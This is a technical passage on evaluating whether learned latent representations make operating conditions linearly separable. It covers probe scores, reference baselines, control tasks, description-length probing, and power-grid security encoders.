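The cross-entropy in the example is 0.30 nats, so the latent carries at least about 0.086 nats of information about the label. Dividing this by H(Y) shows that the probe removes at least 22% of the uncertainty about the label. Kim and colleagues apply this bound to a cooking robot and conclude that accuracy can overstate how well a sensor reveals danger. The bound holds exactly only for averages over all possible data, and an estimate from a small test set can exceed the true information.

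This score depends heavily on calibration. If the probe were overconfident and its log-odds, w·z + b, were all twice as large, the probabilities 0.80, 0.20 and 0.05 would become 0.94, 0.06 and 0.003. The ranking, the alarms and the first four scores in the table would stay the same, but the cross-entropy would rise to 0.405 nats, more than H(Y), making the estimated information negative. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the log-odds by a number T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on the calibration data. Here a T of 2 would restore the original probabilities.

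Temperature scaling only rescales the log-odds, so it can't correct every error. Some engineers give rare unsafe windows extra weight during fitting, which raises all the predicted probabilities of unsafe operation. Correcting that also requires adding a constant to the log-odds.

### The StyleGAN separability score

An earlier score based on entropy comes from research on image generation. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, a network that turns random vectors into realistic images of faces. The study asked whether attributes such as gender corresponded to consistent directions in the latent space. It trained 40 classifiers to label attributes, generated 200,000 images and, for each attribute, kept the half that the classifier was most confident about. It then fitted a linear SVM to predict each attribute from the latent.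 The score is

exp(Σᵢ H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ)),

where Yᵢ is the label for attribute i and Xᵢ is the side of the hyperplane on which the latent falls. A perfect score is 1, and higher is worse. A traditional generator scored 10.78 and StyleGAN 3.79. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a review, describes the score as a measure of disentanglement, meaning how cleanly a latent space keeps different attributes apart.

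In the worked example, 80% of the windows with an alarm and 9.5% of those without one are unsafe, so H(Y|X) is 0.323 nats and the score is 1.38. If the alarms carried no information, the score would be e^0.386, or 1.47. The small difference between these scores shows a weakness of the measure, which does not divide by H(Y). For an attribute that only 1% of images have, even a useless hyperplane would score 1.06.

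The confidence filter also makes the score a poor template for safety tests, because it removes the least certain half of the images, including the borderline cases.

### Scores for a condition on a scale

The usual score for a regression is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of y over the test set. R² can easily fall below zero when the test data differ from the training data. When Tan and colleagues tried to read the force on a robot's wrist from the latents of a camera-only model, R² was −0.28 on tasks that were absent from training.

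R² also depends on how widely the condition varies in the test set. Suppose a probe's typical error in the friction coefficient is 0.1. If friction in the test set has a standard deviation of 0.3, R² is 0.89. If the test set has only dry roads, with a standard deviation of 0.05, R² is −3, even though the typical error is the same. Engineers should therefore also report the typical error on the condition's own scale. If the true friction is 0.45 and braking in time requires at least 0.51, an error of 0.1 is serious because it can make an unsafe road appear safe.

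Averaging R² over several quantities can hide a low score on an important one. In one version of Spotorno and colleagues' vehicle model, the median R² of the one-second forecasts, averaged over six quantities, was 0.82. It was 0.95 for forward speed but only 0.70 for sideways speed, which matters more in a skid.

### Why plots are weak evidence

Many papers support a claim of separability with a two-dimensional plot of the latents, coloured by condition. Some plot two latent coordinates directly. Others use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the latents vary most, or t-SNE, which arranges the points so that close neighbours stay close.

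Classes that overlap in a two-dimensional PCA plot may still be separate in the full latent. Suppose speed and load spread the latents widely along two directions, while friction shifts them slightly but very consistently along a third. PCA will plot the first two directions and leave out friction, although a linear probe would classify it almost perfectly.

In *Hybrid Deep Fault Detection and Isolation*, Arias Chao, Goebel and colleagues (2020) simulated a turbofan engine whose compressor lost between 0.5% and 2% of its efficiency, and trained autoencoders with eight latent coordinates on healthy flights. They plotted only the first two coordinates. Healthy and faulty states overlapped when the encoder received only sensor readings, but formed separate clusters when it also received quantities from a physical model of the engine. The researchers say the plots do not fully evaluate the latent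 representation, but their conclusions attribute the excellent fault detection to the more informative latent representation.

The other six coordinates may have separated the overlapping states. A second network computed a fault score from the sensor-only latent, and this score rose with the severity of the fault, which is some evidence of separation. However, the score crossed the alarm threshold only for the larger losses of efficiency. The detection accuracies don't settle the question either, because only about 60 of the 740 test snapshots were healthy, so calling every snapshot faulty would have scored about 92%. The sensor-only autoencoder scored 24.5%, while the two versions that used the physical model scored 98.7% and 100%. Fitting a linear probe to all eight coordinates, with the fault labels, would have tested separability directly.

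If a straight line separates the classes in a plot of raw latent coordinates or principal components, a hyperplane separates the same points in the full latent space. A gap in a t-SNE plot doesn't guarantee this, because t-SNE is nonlinear and doesn't preserve distances between clusters. In either kind of plot, the gap may come from something other than the operating condition.

In their hydraulic-pump study, Sánchez and colleagues reduced an eight-dimensional latent representation to two dimensions, saw that healthy and faulty data were clearly separated, and concluded that the autoencoder had isolated the most discriminative features. However, their t-SNE plot of the raw sensor data already showed a clear separation, so the encoder may have added little. The data also contain only seven faults, one of which accounts for 58% of the faulty minutes, so a cluster in the plot could be one long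 fault.

Plots are still useful for finding mistakes. Colouring the same points by drive, machine or date often shows whether the clusters follow the condition or the recording.

### Intervals over seeds and episodes

A probe score varies mainly with the drives included in the test set and the random seed used to train the encoder, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training data. When engineers evaluate a particular encoder already in a vehicle, the uncertainty comes from the drives. To claim that a training method produces separable latents, they also need to train several encoders with different seeds.

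Results can vary widely with the random seed. In one of Tan and colleagues' set-ups, the R² for an object's position averaged 0.34 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a single run could have made the method look either useless or fairly good.

The bootstrap is a simple way to compute a 95% confidence interval over the drives. It draws whole drives at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many drives as the test set, then recomputes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

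Suppose the 130 unsafe windows in the worked example came from five drives, with 26 in each. The probe detected all 26 in one drive, 14 in another and none in the other three, so its recall is 0.31. If the windows were independent, the usual 95% interval would be about 0.23 to 0.39. Resampling the five drives instead gives an interval from 0 to 0.71. With so few drives, even this interval is only rough, so reporting the result for each drive is useful. Kim and colleagues had 40 recordings for their wax-heating test, so a tenth set aside for evaluation would be only four.

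Spotorno and colleagues dealt with both sources of variation by training three encoders for each of six simulated vehicles, averaging the three scores within each vehicle, and then resampling the vehicles 10,000 times. To compare two training methods, they first took the difference within each vehicle, which removes the variation caused by some vehicles being easier to predict. In one comparison, giving the model the driver's upcoming commands raised the R² of its one-second forecasts by 0.067, with an interval of 0.049 to 0.084. They also report that the effect was positive in all six vehicles, which is a useful check when there are too few units for the interval to be reliable.

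## Reference scores that give a result its meaning

If a probe distinguishes wet roads from dry ones in 95% of held-out windows, the encoder's training may be the reason. But a probe might score as well on the raw sensor signals, or on the output of an encoder with random weights. Reference scores measure how well a probe does on each of these. They are needed partly because, in a space with enough dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any small set of points, however they are labeled.

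### How much separability comes free

Cover's counting theorem, from 1965, gives the number of ways in which a hyperplane can split N points into two classes. N points have 2^N possible labellings. A hyperplane through the origin of a D-dimensional space can separate

C(N, D) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{D−1} binom(N−1, k)

of them, where binom(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. The theorem requires the points to be in general position, which means that every set of D or fewer points is linearly independent. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost always are.

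A probe's bias term b adds one dimension because it acts as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1. A latent with two numbers therefore has D = 3, and a linear probe can separate C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 ways to label four points with two classes. If the points are the corners of a square, the probe cannot separate the two labellings that put each class on its own diagonal.

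*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's proof, which adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane can produce a given split of the existing points while passing through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the split yields two labellings; if not, the split yields one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point reduces the dimension by one, so C(N, D−1) of the existing splits yield two labellings. Hence C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1), which leads to the formula.

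For a 64-number latent with a bias term, D is 65. The chance that a hyperplane can separate randomly assigned labels is C(N, 65)/2^N, which equals the chance of getting at most 64 heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin.

| Recordings (N) | Chance that random labels are separable |
|---|---|
| 65 or fewer | 100% |
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 130 | 50% |
| 150 | About 5% |
| 200 | Less than one in a million |

The drop around 2D becomes sharper, relative to D, as the dimension grows. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, call 2D, the halfway point, the separation capacity, and note that fewer labellings are separable when the points are not in general position. They extend the count to data with low-dimensional structure in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026). For example, if the latents lay exactly in a flat ten-dimensional part of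 the latent space, D would be 11 and the capacity only 22 recordings. But a little noise in the other 54 directions would restore general position, and a probe with no penalty on its weights could use that noise to fit the labels.

N should count independent recordings, which in the earlier example means the 20 drives and not the 119,220 windows.

### What held-out data leaves open

Testing on held-out drives can detect this kind of memorisation, because a hyperplane fitted to random labels does no better than chance on new drives. It does not show whether training the encoder produced the separability.

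*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why an untrained encoder can also pass a linear probe test. With enough random nonlinear features, a linear readout can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. This covers the average error over all inputs, so a probe fitted on enough data would also work on new recordings. In the paper's simulation, two numbers passed through 256 fixed random cosines and then a small network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 outputs, linear regression recovered the two numbers with an R² close to 1, as it did from a trained network.

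### Guessing and shuffled labels

Each reference below should use the same data split and the same search for a penalty as the main probe.

The simplest reference always predicts the most common class, which shows how much of the score comes from class balance. In the earlier worked example, this gave an accuracy of 0.87 without using the latent. A stricter reference also uses something the engineer already knows, such as the date or place. If most January drives were on snow, a road-surface probe should beat a guess based on the date. For networks that process sequences, *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a baseline that depends only on position in the sequence.

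Shuffled labels show what score the probe and the data split can produce when the latent is unrelated to the label. The engineer reassigns the labels at random, refits the probe and repeats this many times. The real score should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. *Refit the Probe* shuffles labels between whole sequences. On a task where guessing scores 0.5, its average accuracies with shuffled labels stayed between 0.498 and 0.502.

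For driving data, the engineer should shuffle labels between whole drives. Suppose they shuffle the dry and snowy labels among the 20 drives but still split the data by window. The probe will score close to 100% on meaningless labels, because its training set includes windows from every drive's cluster. That high score exposes the leakage. Shuffling the labels of individual windows would hide it, since the score would fall to about 50% under any split.

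The error on shuffled targets also provides a common scale for conditions with different units. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) expresses each probe's error as a percentage of this error, so a probe that scores 100% is no better than the control.

### The raw input and the untrained encoder

A linear probe on the raw input shows whether the encoding was needed to separate the conditions linearly. If this probe scores as well as the one on the latent, the conditions were already linearly separable in the sensor data and the encoder only preserved that separation. This may be all an engineer needs from a shorter vector, but it is not evidence that the encoder learned to separate the conditions.

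The raw-input probe has more weights than the latent probe, which can make the comparison unfair. Spotorno and colleagues feed their encoder 22 signals at 25 instants, or 550 numbers. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane in that space has an even chance of separating 1,102 randomly labelled points, while in the 64-number latent space it has an even chance of separating only 130. With few drives, the raw-input probe may overfit and score badly even if the condition is easy to read from the input. Choosing its penalty separately helps, and so does first reducing the input to 64 principal components.

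Comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one of the same architecture shows what training added. Spotorno and colleagues started both encoders from the same random seed, and the untrained one scored slightly higher.

The probe's penalty can distort this comparison too. Kutluozen and colleagues probed the image encoder DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. With one fixed penalty, R² averaged 0.88 for the trained encoder and 0.33 for an untrained copy. The untrained latents varied less, so their probe needed larger weights, which the penalty discouraged. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained score rose to 0.66. The fixed penalty had caused much of the apparent benefit of training, although a clear gap remained for the small animals.

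When an untrained encoder scores well, two further tests can still distinguish it from a trained one. The first reverses the regression and predicts the latent from the conditions. In the same experiments, the positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained latents and 2% in the untrained ones. The second applies the probe to new circumstances, in this case scenes drawn in another style. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained encoder and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The gap between the encoders persisted, which is good evidence that training contributed something that survives a change of style.

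An untrained version can also serve as the reference for other trained components. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested a robot planner that relies on a trained predictor. In a snow condition, the planner closed a door in 28 of 30 trials with the trained predictor and in none with an untrained one. In clean conditions, with a different encoder, the counts were 28 and 27, so success there was not evidence that the trained predictor mattered.

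### A nonlinear probe and a supervised ceiling

A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. If it scores well above the linear probe, the latent contains information about the condition that a flat boundary cannot fully extract. It can also score below the linear probe because a network is harder to fit, so a lower score is more likely to reflect poor fitting than missing information. *Refit the Probe* reports linear and nonlinear scores of 0.961 and 0.969 in one comparison, and 0.560 and 0.525 in another.

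Some conditions, such as speed, are hard to read from a single image. For a camera-based model, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* uses a nonlinear probe that takes three consecutive latents as input. This is a fair test only if the downstream component also receives several latents.

A supervised model that learns the condition directly from the same observations gives a practical ceiling. If it fails too, the sensor data may not contain the information about the condition that the encoder was meant to preserve. The stiffness estimator in Tan and colleagues' pushing simulation was such a reference. Spotorno and colleagues give their supervised forecaster the same hidden width and training budget as the readout from the latent, so that greater capacity doesn't explain a higher ceiling.

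More labels or a larger model might raise this ceiling. A probe can also exceed it if the encoder learned from unlabelled recordings that far outnumber the supervised model's labelled ones.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well by recognising individual items and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability. They probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word by a vector that depends on its context, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. In their control task, every distinct word receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define

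selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but had a much greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

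With sensor data, the engineer can assign random labels to vehicles instead of words. Each vehicle keeps its label for all its drives, and the training and test sets contain different drives of the same vehicles. A high control score means that the probe can recognise vehicles from their latents. If some vehicles drove mostly on snow, the probe may be predicting the road surface by recognising the vehicle.

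The control task needs the repeated labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a control task simply as assigning random labels to inputs. But if every window had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new windows, so the control score would be at chance and selectivity would only measure accuracy above chance.

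Engineers can design a control around any shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict, from a language model's internal states, whether an intervention using each state will succeed. Interventions using states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another. Similar controls for a vehicle could use sections of the route instead of positions in the chain.

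A probe can get a high control score without being too powerful. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. According to the paper, the representation itself may help with the control task. A latent that clearly identifies the vehicle would raise the control score in the same way, so selectivity is more useful for comparing probes on one latent than for comparing encoders.

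### Description-length probing

Restricting the probe's size or its training data makes memorisation harder, but *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, warns that it could make the probe miss complex structure. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort the probe needs to reach a good score.

They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the latents, while only the sender has the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits to send, so well-predicted labels are cheap. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of t₁ labels costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total is

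L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose 160 drives each have one wet or dry label, and an engineer compares a trained encoder with an untrained one.

| Block | Labels | Bits per label, trained | Bits per label, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
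| 5 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 160 | 37 bits | 57 bits |

Both probes predict the last block equally well, so an ordinary test at the end would show no difference between them. The description lengths differ because the trained encoder's probe needed fewer drives to reach that performance.

On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov found that a small neural network was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), yet the description length was 302 kilobits for the control labels and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the control task in 8 of the 10 probe designs they tried, but the control labels never had the shorter description length. When they compared a trained ELMo layer with a randomly initialised one, accuracy on parts of speech differed by only about two points (97.8% against 95.7%), while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

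A second version of the method counts the bits needed to describe both the labels and the probe's weights, and it gave similar results. The online version is easier to use because it only requires refitting an ordinary probe. With sensor data, each block should consist of whole drives, in random order.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the predictors that a reader can use. Let V be that set of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any of them can achieve when predicting the label Y from the latent Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without the latent. The usable information is

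I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

Suppose four equal clusters lie at the corners of a square, with coordinates z₁ and z₂ each equal to +1 or −1. Recordings at light load lie on one diagonal and those at heavy load on the other, so the load depends on whether z₁ and z₂ have the same sign. The best logistic regression gives every point a probability of one half. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, the same as without the latent, so the usable information is zero. If V contained every possible function, the usable information would be 1 bit.

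If another layer of the encoder adds the coordinate z₁z₂, logistic regression can separate the loads perfectly, and the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The mutual information was already 1 bit, and the extra layer only made it usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which does the same for a coded message.

The earlier lower bound on mutual information, H(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy, therefore also estimates how much information a linear probe can use. In the worked example with 130 unsafe windows, the estimate was about 0.12 bits. R² for linear regression is a special case of the same measure, apart from a factor equal to the condition's variance.

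*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for single inputs, which is negative when the model would have predicted better without the input. An engineer could list the windows with negative values to see where the latent makes the probe's predictions worse.

### How powerful should the probe be?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the strongest probe available. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the property. The probe's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on that information, so a weaker probe understates it more. They therefore reject the distinction between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the representation.

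They accept an awkward consequence of this argument. Encoding a sentence cannot add information, and the language model BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors. If so, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe could recover the sentence from them. Its score would measure how well sentences determine grammar, and we would learn nothing about BERT from it.

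The main reply is that a simple downstream component cannot use a perfect probe to read the latent. A braking system that compares a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates with a threshold needs friction to vary along some direction of the latent, even if a large network could recover friction without this. Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes may show whether downstream components can easily use the information, and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Description length and usable information are two candidates for that definition.

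Their own results support this reply. They compared BERT with fastText, whose vectors ignore a word's context, using strong neural probes for both. Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, an advantage of 0.16 bits for BERT. In six of the eleven languages, however, BERT was no better than fastText. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because they also identify the word. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of learning from limited data. Even the strongest available probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract.

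Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language. They prefer to compare the representation with a simpler one. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is randomised.

There is good reason to test a sensor encoder with both a strong probe and a probe that has the same form as the downstream component. Compressing 550 noisy readings into 64 numbers can destroy information, and the strong probe can help distinguish lost information from information that is present but hard to extract. The probe that matches the downstream component is a better guide to whether that component can use the latent.

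### Interpreting the scores together

The table applies only if the probe scores at chance when the engineer shuffles labels between drives. If it scores higher, the data split probably leaks, and the other scores are unreliable. A "high" score is one that is good enough for the intended use. A difference between two columns counts only if it is larger than the uncertainty over drives.

| Linear probe on latent | Linear probe on raw input | Linear probe on untrained encoder | Nonlinear probe on latent | Supervised ceiling | Conclusion |
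|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | High | High | Training made the conditions linearly separable |
| High | High | Either | High | High | The sensor data already separated the conditions linearly, and the encoder preserved this |
| High | Low | High | High | High | The architecture separates the conditions even without training |
| Low | Low | High | High | High | Training made the condition harder to read linearly |
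| Low | Low | Low | High | High | The latent contains the condition, but a flat boundary cannot extract it |
| Low | High | Either | Low | High | The encoder has probably discarded a condition that was easy to read |
| Low | Low | Either | Low | High | The observations reveal the condition, but the encoder may have discarded it or the probes may need more data |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | There is no evidence that the observations reveal the condition; try another sensor or more labels |
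| High | Low | Low | High | Low | The supervised model is a poor ceiling and needs more labels or better training |

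## Encoders trained partly on the labels: power-grid security

Reference scores are harder to interpret when the encoder has already trained on the labels that the probe predicts, as many power-grid encoders have.

### What the label "insecure" records

Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, distinguish static from dynamic security. A grid is statically secure if the state it settles into after a contingency respects equipment ratings and voltage limits, and dynamically secure if it survives the transition to that state. They report that most operators do not assess dynamic security in real time and instead set stricter static limits.

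Za'ter and colleagues label a case insecure if it violates any of four criteria:

- **Transient stability:** the transient stability index must be at least 10%, which means that no two generators may drift more than about 295 degrees apart.
- **Small-signal stability:** slow oscillations between regions of the grid, at 0.25 to 1 Hz, must have a damping ratio of at least 3%. At 3%, an oscillation loses about 17% of its amplitude in each cycle.
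- **Voltage stability:** no voltage may stay outside 0.8 to 1.1 times its nominal value for more than half a second.
- **Static security:** lines must not be overloaded. The measure is an index, Σ wᵢ(Sᵢ/Sᵢ,max)^p, where Sᵢ is the average power flow on line i, Sᵢ,max is its maximum and wᵢ is a weight. The paper does not give the threshold.

Combining the criteria into one label makes linear separation harder. Suppose an ideal latent had two coordinates, the voltage margin and the damping margin, each positive when the grid meets that criterion. Each criterion would then have its own hyperplane that separates it perfectly. But if the grid is secure only when it meets both criteria, the points (3, −1) and (−1, 3) are insecure, while (1, 1), halfway between them, is secure. The convex hull of the insecure points therefore contains a secure one, so no hyperplane can separate the combined label.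 A linear probe should predict each criterion separately.

The choice of simulated cases also affects the score. *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (2025) notes that records from real grids mostly show stable states, whereas most possible operating points are insecure. It therefore builds data sets from points close to the security boundary, with equal numbers on each side. Those points will be harder for a probe to separate than a mixture of very safe and very unsafe ones.

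### From pre-training to a joint loss

Sun and colleagues published their grid encoder online in October 2018. They used a static label that marks a state as unsafe if the grid would have to cut off some customers' load after a line outage. They first trained the encoder's layers one at a time as autoencoders, without labels. They then attached a logistic regression to the latent and trained the whole network on the safety labels. The loss in this second stage combines a cross-entropy that counts unsafe states more heavily, two terms that reward detecting them, and a penalty on large network weights. It has no reconstruction term.

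A decision tree then classified states from the latent. For an outage of line 54, Sun and colleagues compared the share of unsafe states that the tree found with different inputs. (They call this share "precision", but its usual name is recall.)

| Input to the decision tree | Unsafe states found |
|---|---|
| 604 original quantities | 66% |
| 100 principal components | 52% |
| Two numbers from a one-layer encoder | 58% |
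| Two numbers from a deep encoder, ordinary cross-entropy | 77% |
| Two numbers from a deep encoder, full loss | 92% |

The tree trained on the original quantities averaged 97.35% accuracy. But one test set had 1,392 safe states and only 33 unsafe ones, so always answering "safe" would have been 97.7% accurate on that set.

*A Confidence-Aware Machine Learning Framework for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to dynamic security and to 22 contingencies in one network. It added a conditional mask, which reserves some neurons in each layer for particular contingencies and switches them off for the others. The remaining neurons learn what the contingencies have in common. The final loss also contains only a classification term.

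Za'ter and colleagues kept the conditional design but trained on reconstruction and classification together, using the weighted sum given earlier. The reconstruction term is

L_recon = ‖x − D(E(x, c), c)‖²,

where D is the decoder and c is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the contingency. Since the encoder receives c as an input, a probe that identifies the contingency from the latent shows only that the encoder passed c on. The decoder receives c too, so reconstruction gives the encoder little reason to keep it.

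The paper prints the classification term as

L_class = −Σ yᵢ log C(E(xᵢ, cᵢ)),

where C is the classifier's output and yᵢ is 1 for a secure case and 0 for an insecure one. Taken literally, insecure cases would contribute nothing, and a classifier that always answered "secure" would minimise the loss. Za'ter and colleagues presumably used the standard cross-entropy, which has a matching term for insecure cases.

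Training has three stages:

| Stage | α (reconstruction) | β (classification) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1 | 0 |
| Joint training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Final tuning | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The warm-up prevents the classifier from learning from nearly random latents. The weights alone do not show how strongly the labels shape the latent, because one term is a squared error over all the measurements and the other is a log-probability, and the two can differ greatly in size.

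### Results on the 68-bus grid

Za'ter and colleagues tested the method on the IEEE 68-bus system, a simplified model of the New England and New York grids with 68 nodes (buses) and 16 generators. They varied the loads by up to 50% either way and simulated faults near generators, disconnecting a line after each fault. The test used 4,000 cases from 22 topologies, 21 of which also appeared in training.

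The main score is F2, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

A detector with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8 scores 0.95, while one with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 1 scores 0.83. The joint method averaged about 0.95, compared with 0.925 for the method of Zhang and colleagues, 0.85 for a support vector machine, 0.84 for an ordinary neural network and 0.74 for a decision tree.

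F2 also needs a reference score. If 40% of cases are insecure, calling every case insecure gives a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F2 of 0.77. If the classes had roughly this balance here, the decision tree scored lower than that.

Most of the methods did far worse on the topology that was missing from training. Za'ter and colleagues had deliberately chosen two topologies that differed greatly from the standard one, and put one of them in the training data. Only the one left out became an outlier, which suggests that the methods failed because the topology was new and not just because it was unusual. But one held-out topology is very little evidence. Their remedy is to compare each new topology with the known ones, using a summary of the network's structure, and to retrain if the difference exceeds a threshold. The comparison can warn an operator that the encoder may be unreliable,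 but it does not make the encoder work on a new topology.

The bad-data test shifted each input slightly in the direction that most increased a neural network's error. F2 fell by about 0.2 for decision trees and support vector machines, by 0.14 to 0.17 for ordinary neural networks, and by only 0.03 for the methods with autoencoders. This is some evidence that the encoders ignore small disturbances. But the shifts came from a separately trained network, and an attack designed against the encoder itself could do more damage. Missing measurements and large sensor faults may also have different effects.

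### Several labels, and a model without a grid encoder

In their follow-up paper, *Leveraging Multi-Task Learning for Multi-Label Power System Security Assessment* (2025), Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge predict the four criteria separately. They connect one shared encoder to four small neural networks, one for each criterion. The paper describes a reconstruction loss, but its overall training objective is a weighted sum of only the four classification losses. By that formula, the labels shape the encoder even more than in the earlier joint method.

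The follow-up reports a true positive rate of 97.8% and a true negative rate of 95.8%, compared with 94.2% and 94.7% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. The researchers also left out each topology in turn and found that the shared encoder scored higher and more consistently than a version with a single output network. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 test, which held out only one topology.

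In another test, they left one criterion out of training at a time. The mean overall security score stayed between 94.8% and 95.2%. This result does not show that the latent representation contains the missing criterion, because they did not freeze the encoder and train a new classifier to predict it.

Arowolo and colleagues returned to the 68-bus grid in 2026 with a tabular foundation model, a network pre-trained on 100 million synthetic tables. The model receives labelled grid states as examples and predicts the labels of new states without further training. Its scores are a useful reference for studies that train a grid encoder and examine its latent representation, though this study does neither.

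With 12,000 labelled states per contingency, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 97.7% from the original measurements. A high score alone therefore does not show that an encoder has made security easier to predict. The study also includes a linear method that predicts all 22 contingencies together. With 1,200 states per contingency, its balanced accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 93.5% for the foundation model.

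Part of that gap comes from how the linear method was fitted. For a contingency where only 1% of states were insecure, the linear method found 3% of those insecure states, while the foundation model found 59%. Arowolo and colleagues explain that the linear method's squared-error loss gives every state equal weight, so the secure majority determines the boundary. A logistic regression with extra weight on insecure states would be a fairer test of whether the measurements are already linearly separable.

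### What the studies offer as evidence of separability

| Study | What the encoder trained on | Evidence of separability |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Reconstruction, then safety labels | Two-dimensional plots of training states; scores of a decision tree |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stability labels in the final loss | Classification scores of the whole network |
| Za'ter and colleagues, 2024 | Reconstruction and one security label | F2 of a neural network |
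| Za'ter and colleagues, 2025 | Four security labels | F2 and detection rates of four neural networks |
| Arowolo and colleagues | No grid encoder | None for a latent; scores of linear and nonlinear classifiers on the measurements |

None of these studies reports the score of a linear probe on a frozen latent. Sun and colleagues come closest because they trained a logistic regression on the latent, but they report scores only for the decision tree, whose boundary can be stepped rather than straight.

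### Why separability on the training labels is circular

A classification loss pushes the labelled classes apart. This is easiest to see when a logistic regression reads the latent, as in the encoder of Sun and colleagues. Let p be the predicted probability that a state is secure, and let y be 1 if it is secure and 0 if not. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the latent is

∂L/∂z = (p − y)w.

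Training moves latents against this gradient. It pushes secure states along w, in proportion to 1 − p, and insecure states in the opposite direction, in proportion to p. Because w is perpendicular to the boundary, training separates the classes along the direction that a linear probe would use.

In practice, training moves latents by changing encoder weights that all states share, so similar states tend to move together. But a large enough network can separate its training states even if their labels are random. Sun and colleagues plot training states, and the gap between the safe and unsafe ones widens from the first epoch to the hundredth. Successful training on the labels should widen this gap whether or not the encoder has learned anything else about the grid.

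Separability on held-out states is better evidence, since it shows that the network can predict security for new cases. However, when the classifier is a logistic regression, this separability is just the network's ordinary test accuracy. When the classifier is a neural network, training separates the classes along that network's boundary, which may be curved, so an F2 of 0.95 is compatible with a poor linear probe score.

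Training on labels can also remove information about operating conditions. An encoder trained only on a classification loss could minimize it by mapping every secure state to one latent and every insecure state to another. The latent would then separate the labels perfectly but would not distinguish light load from heavy load, or a voltage problem from an oscillation. The reconstruction term discourages this collapse, which is a good reason to keep it.

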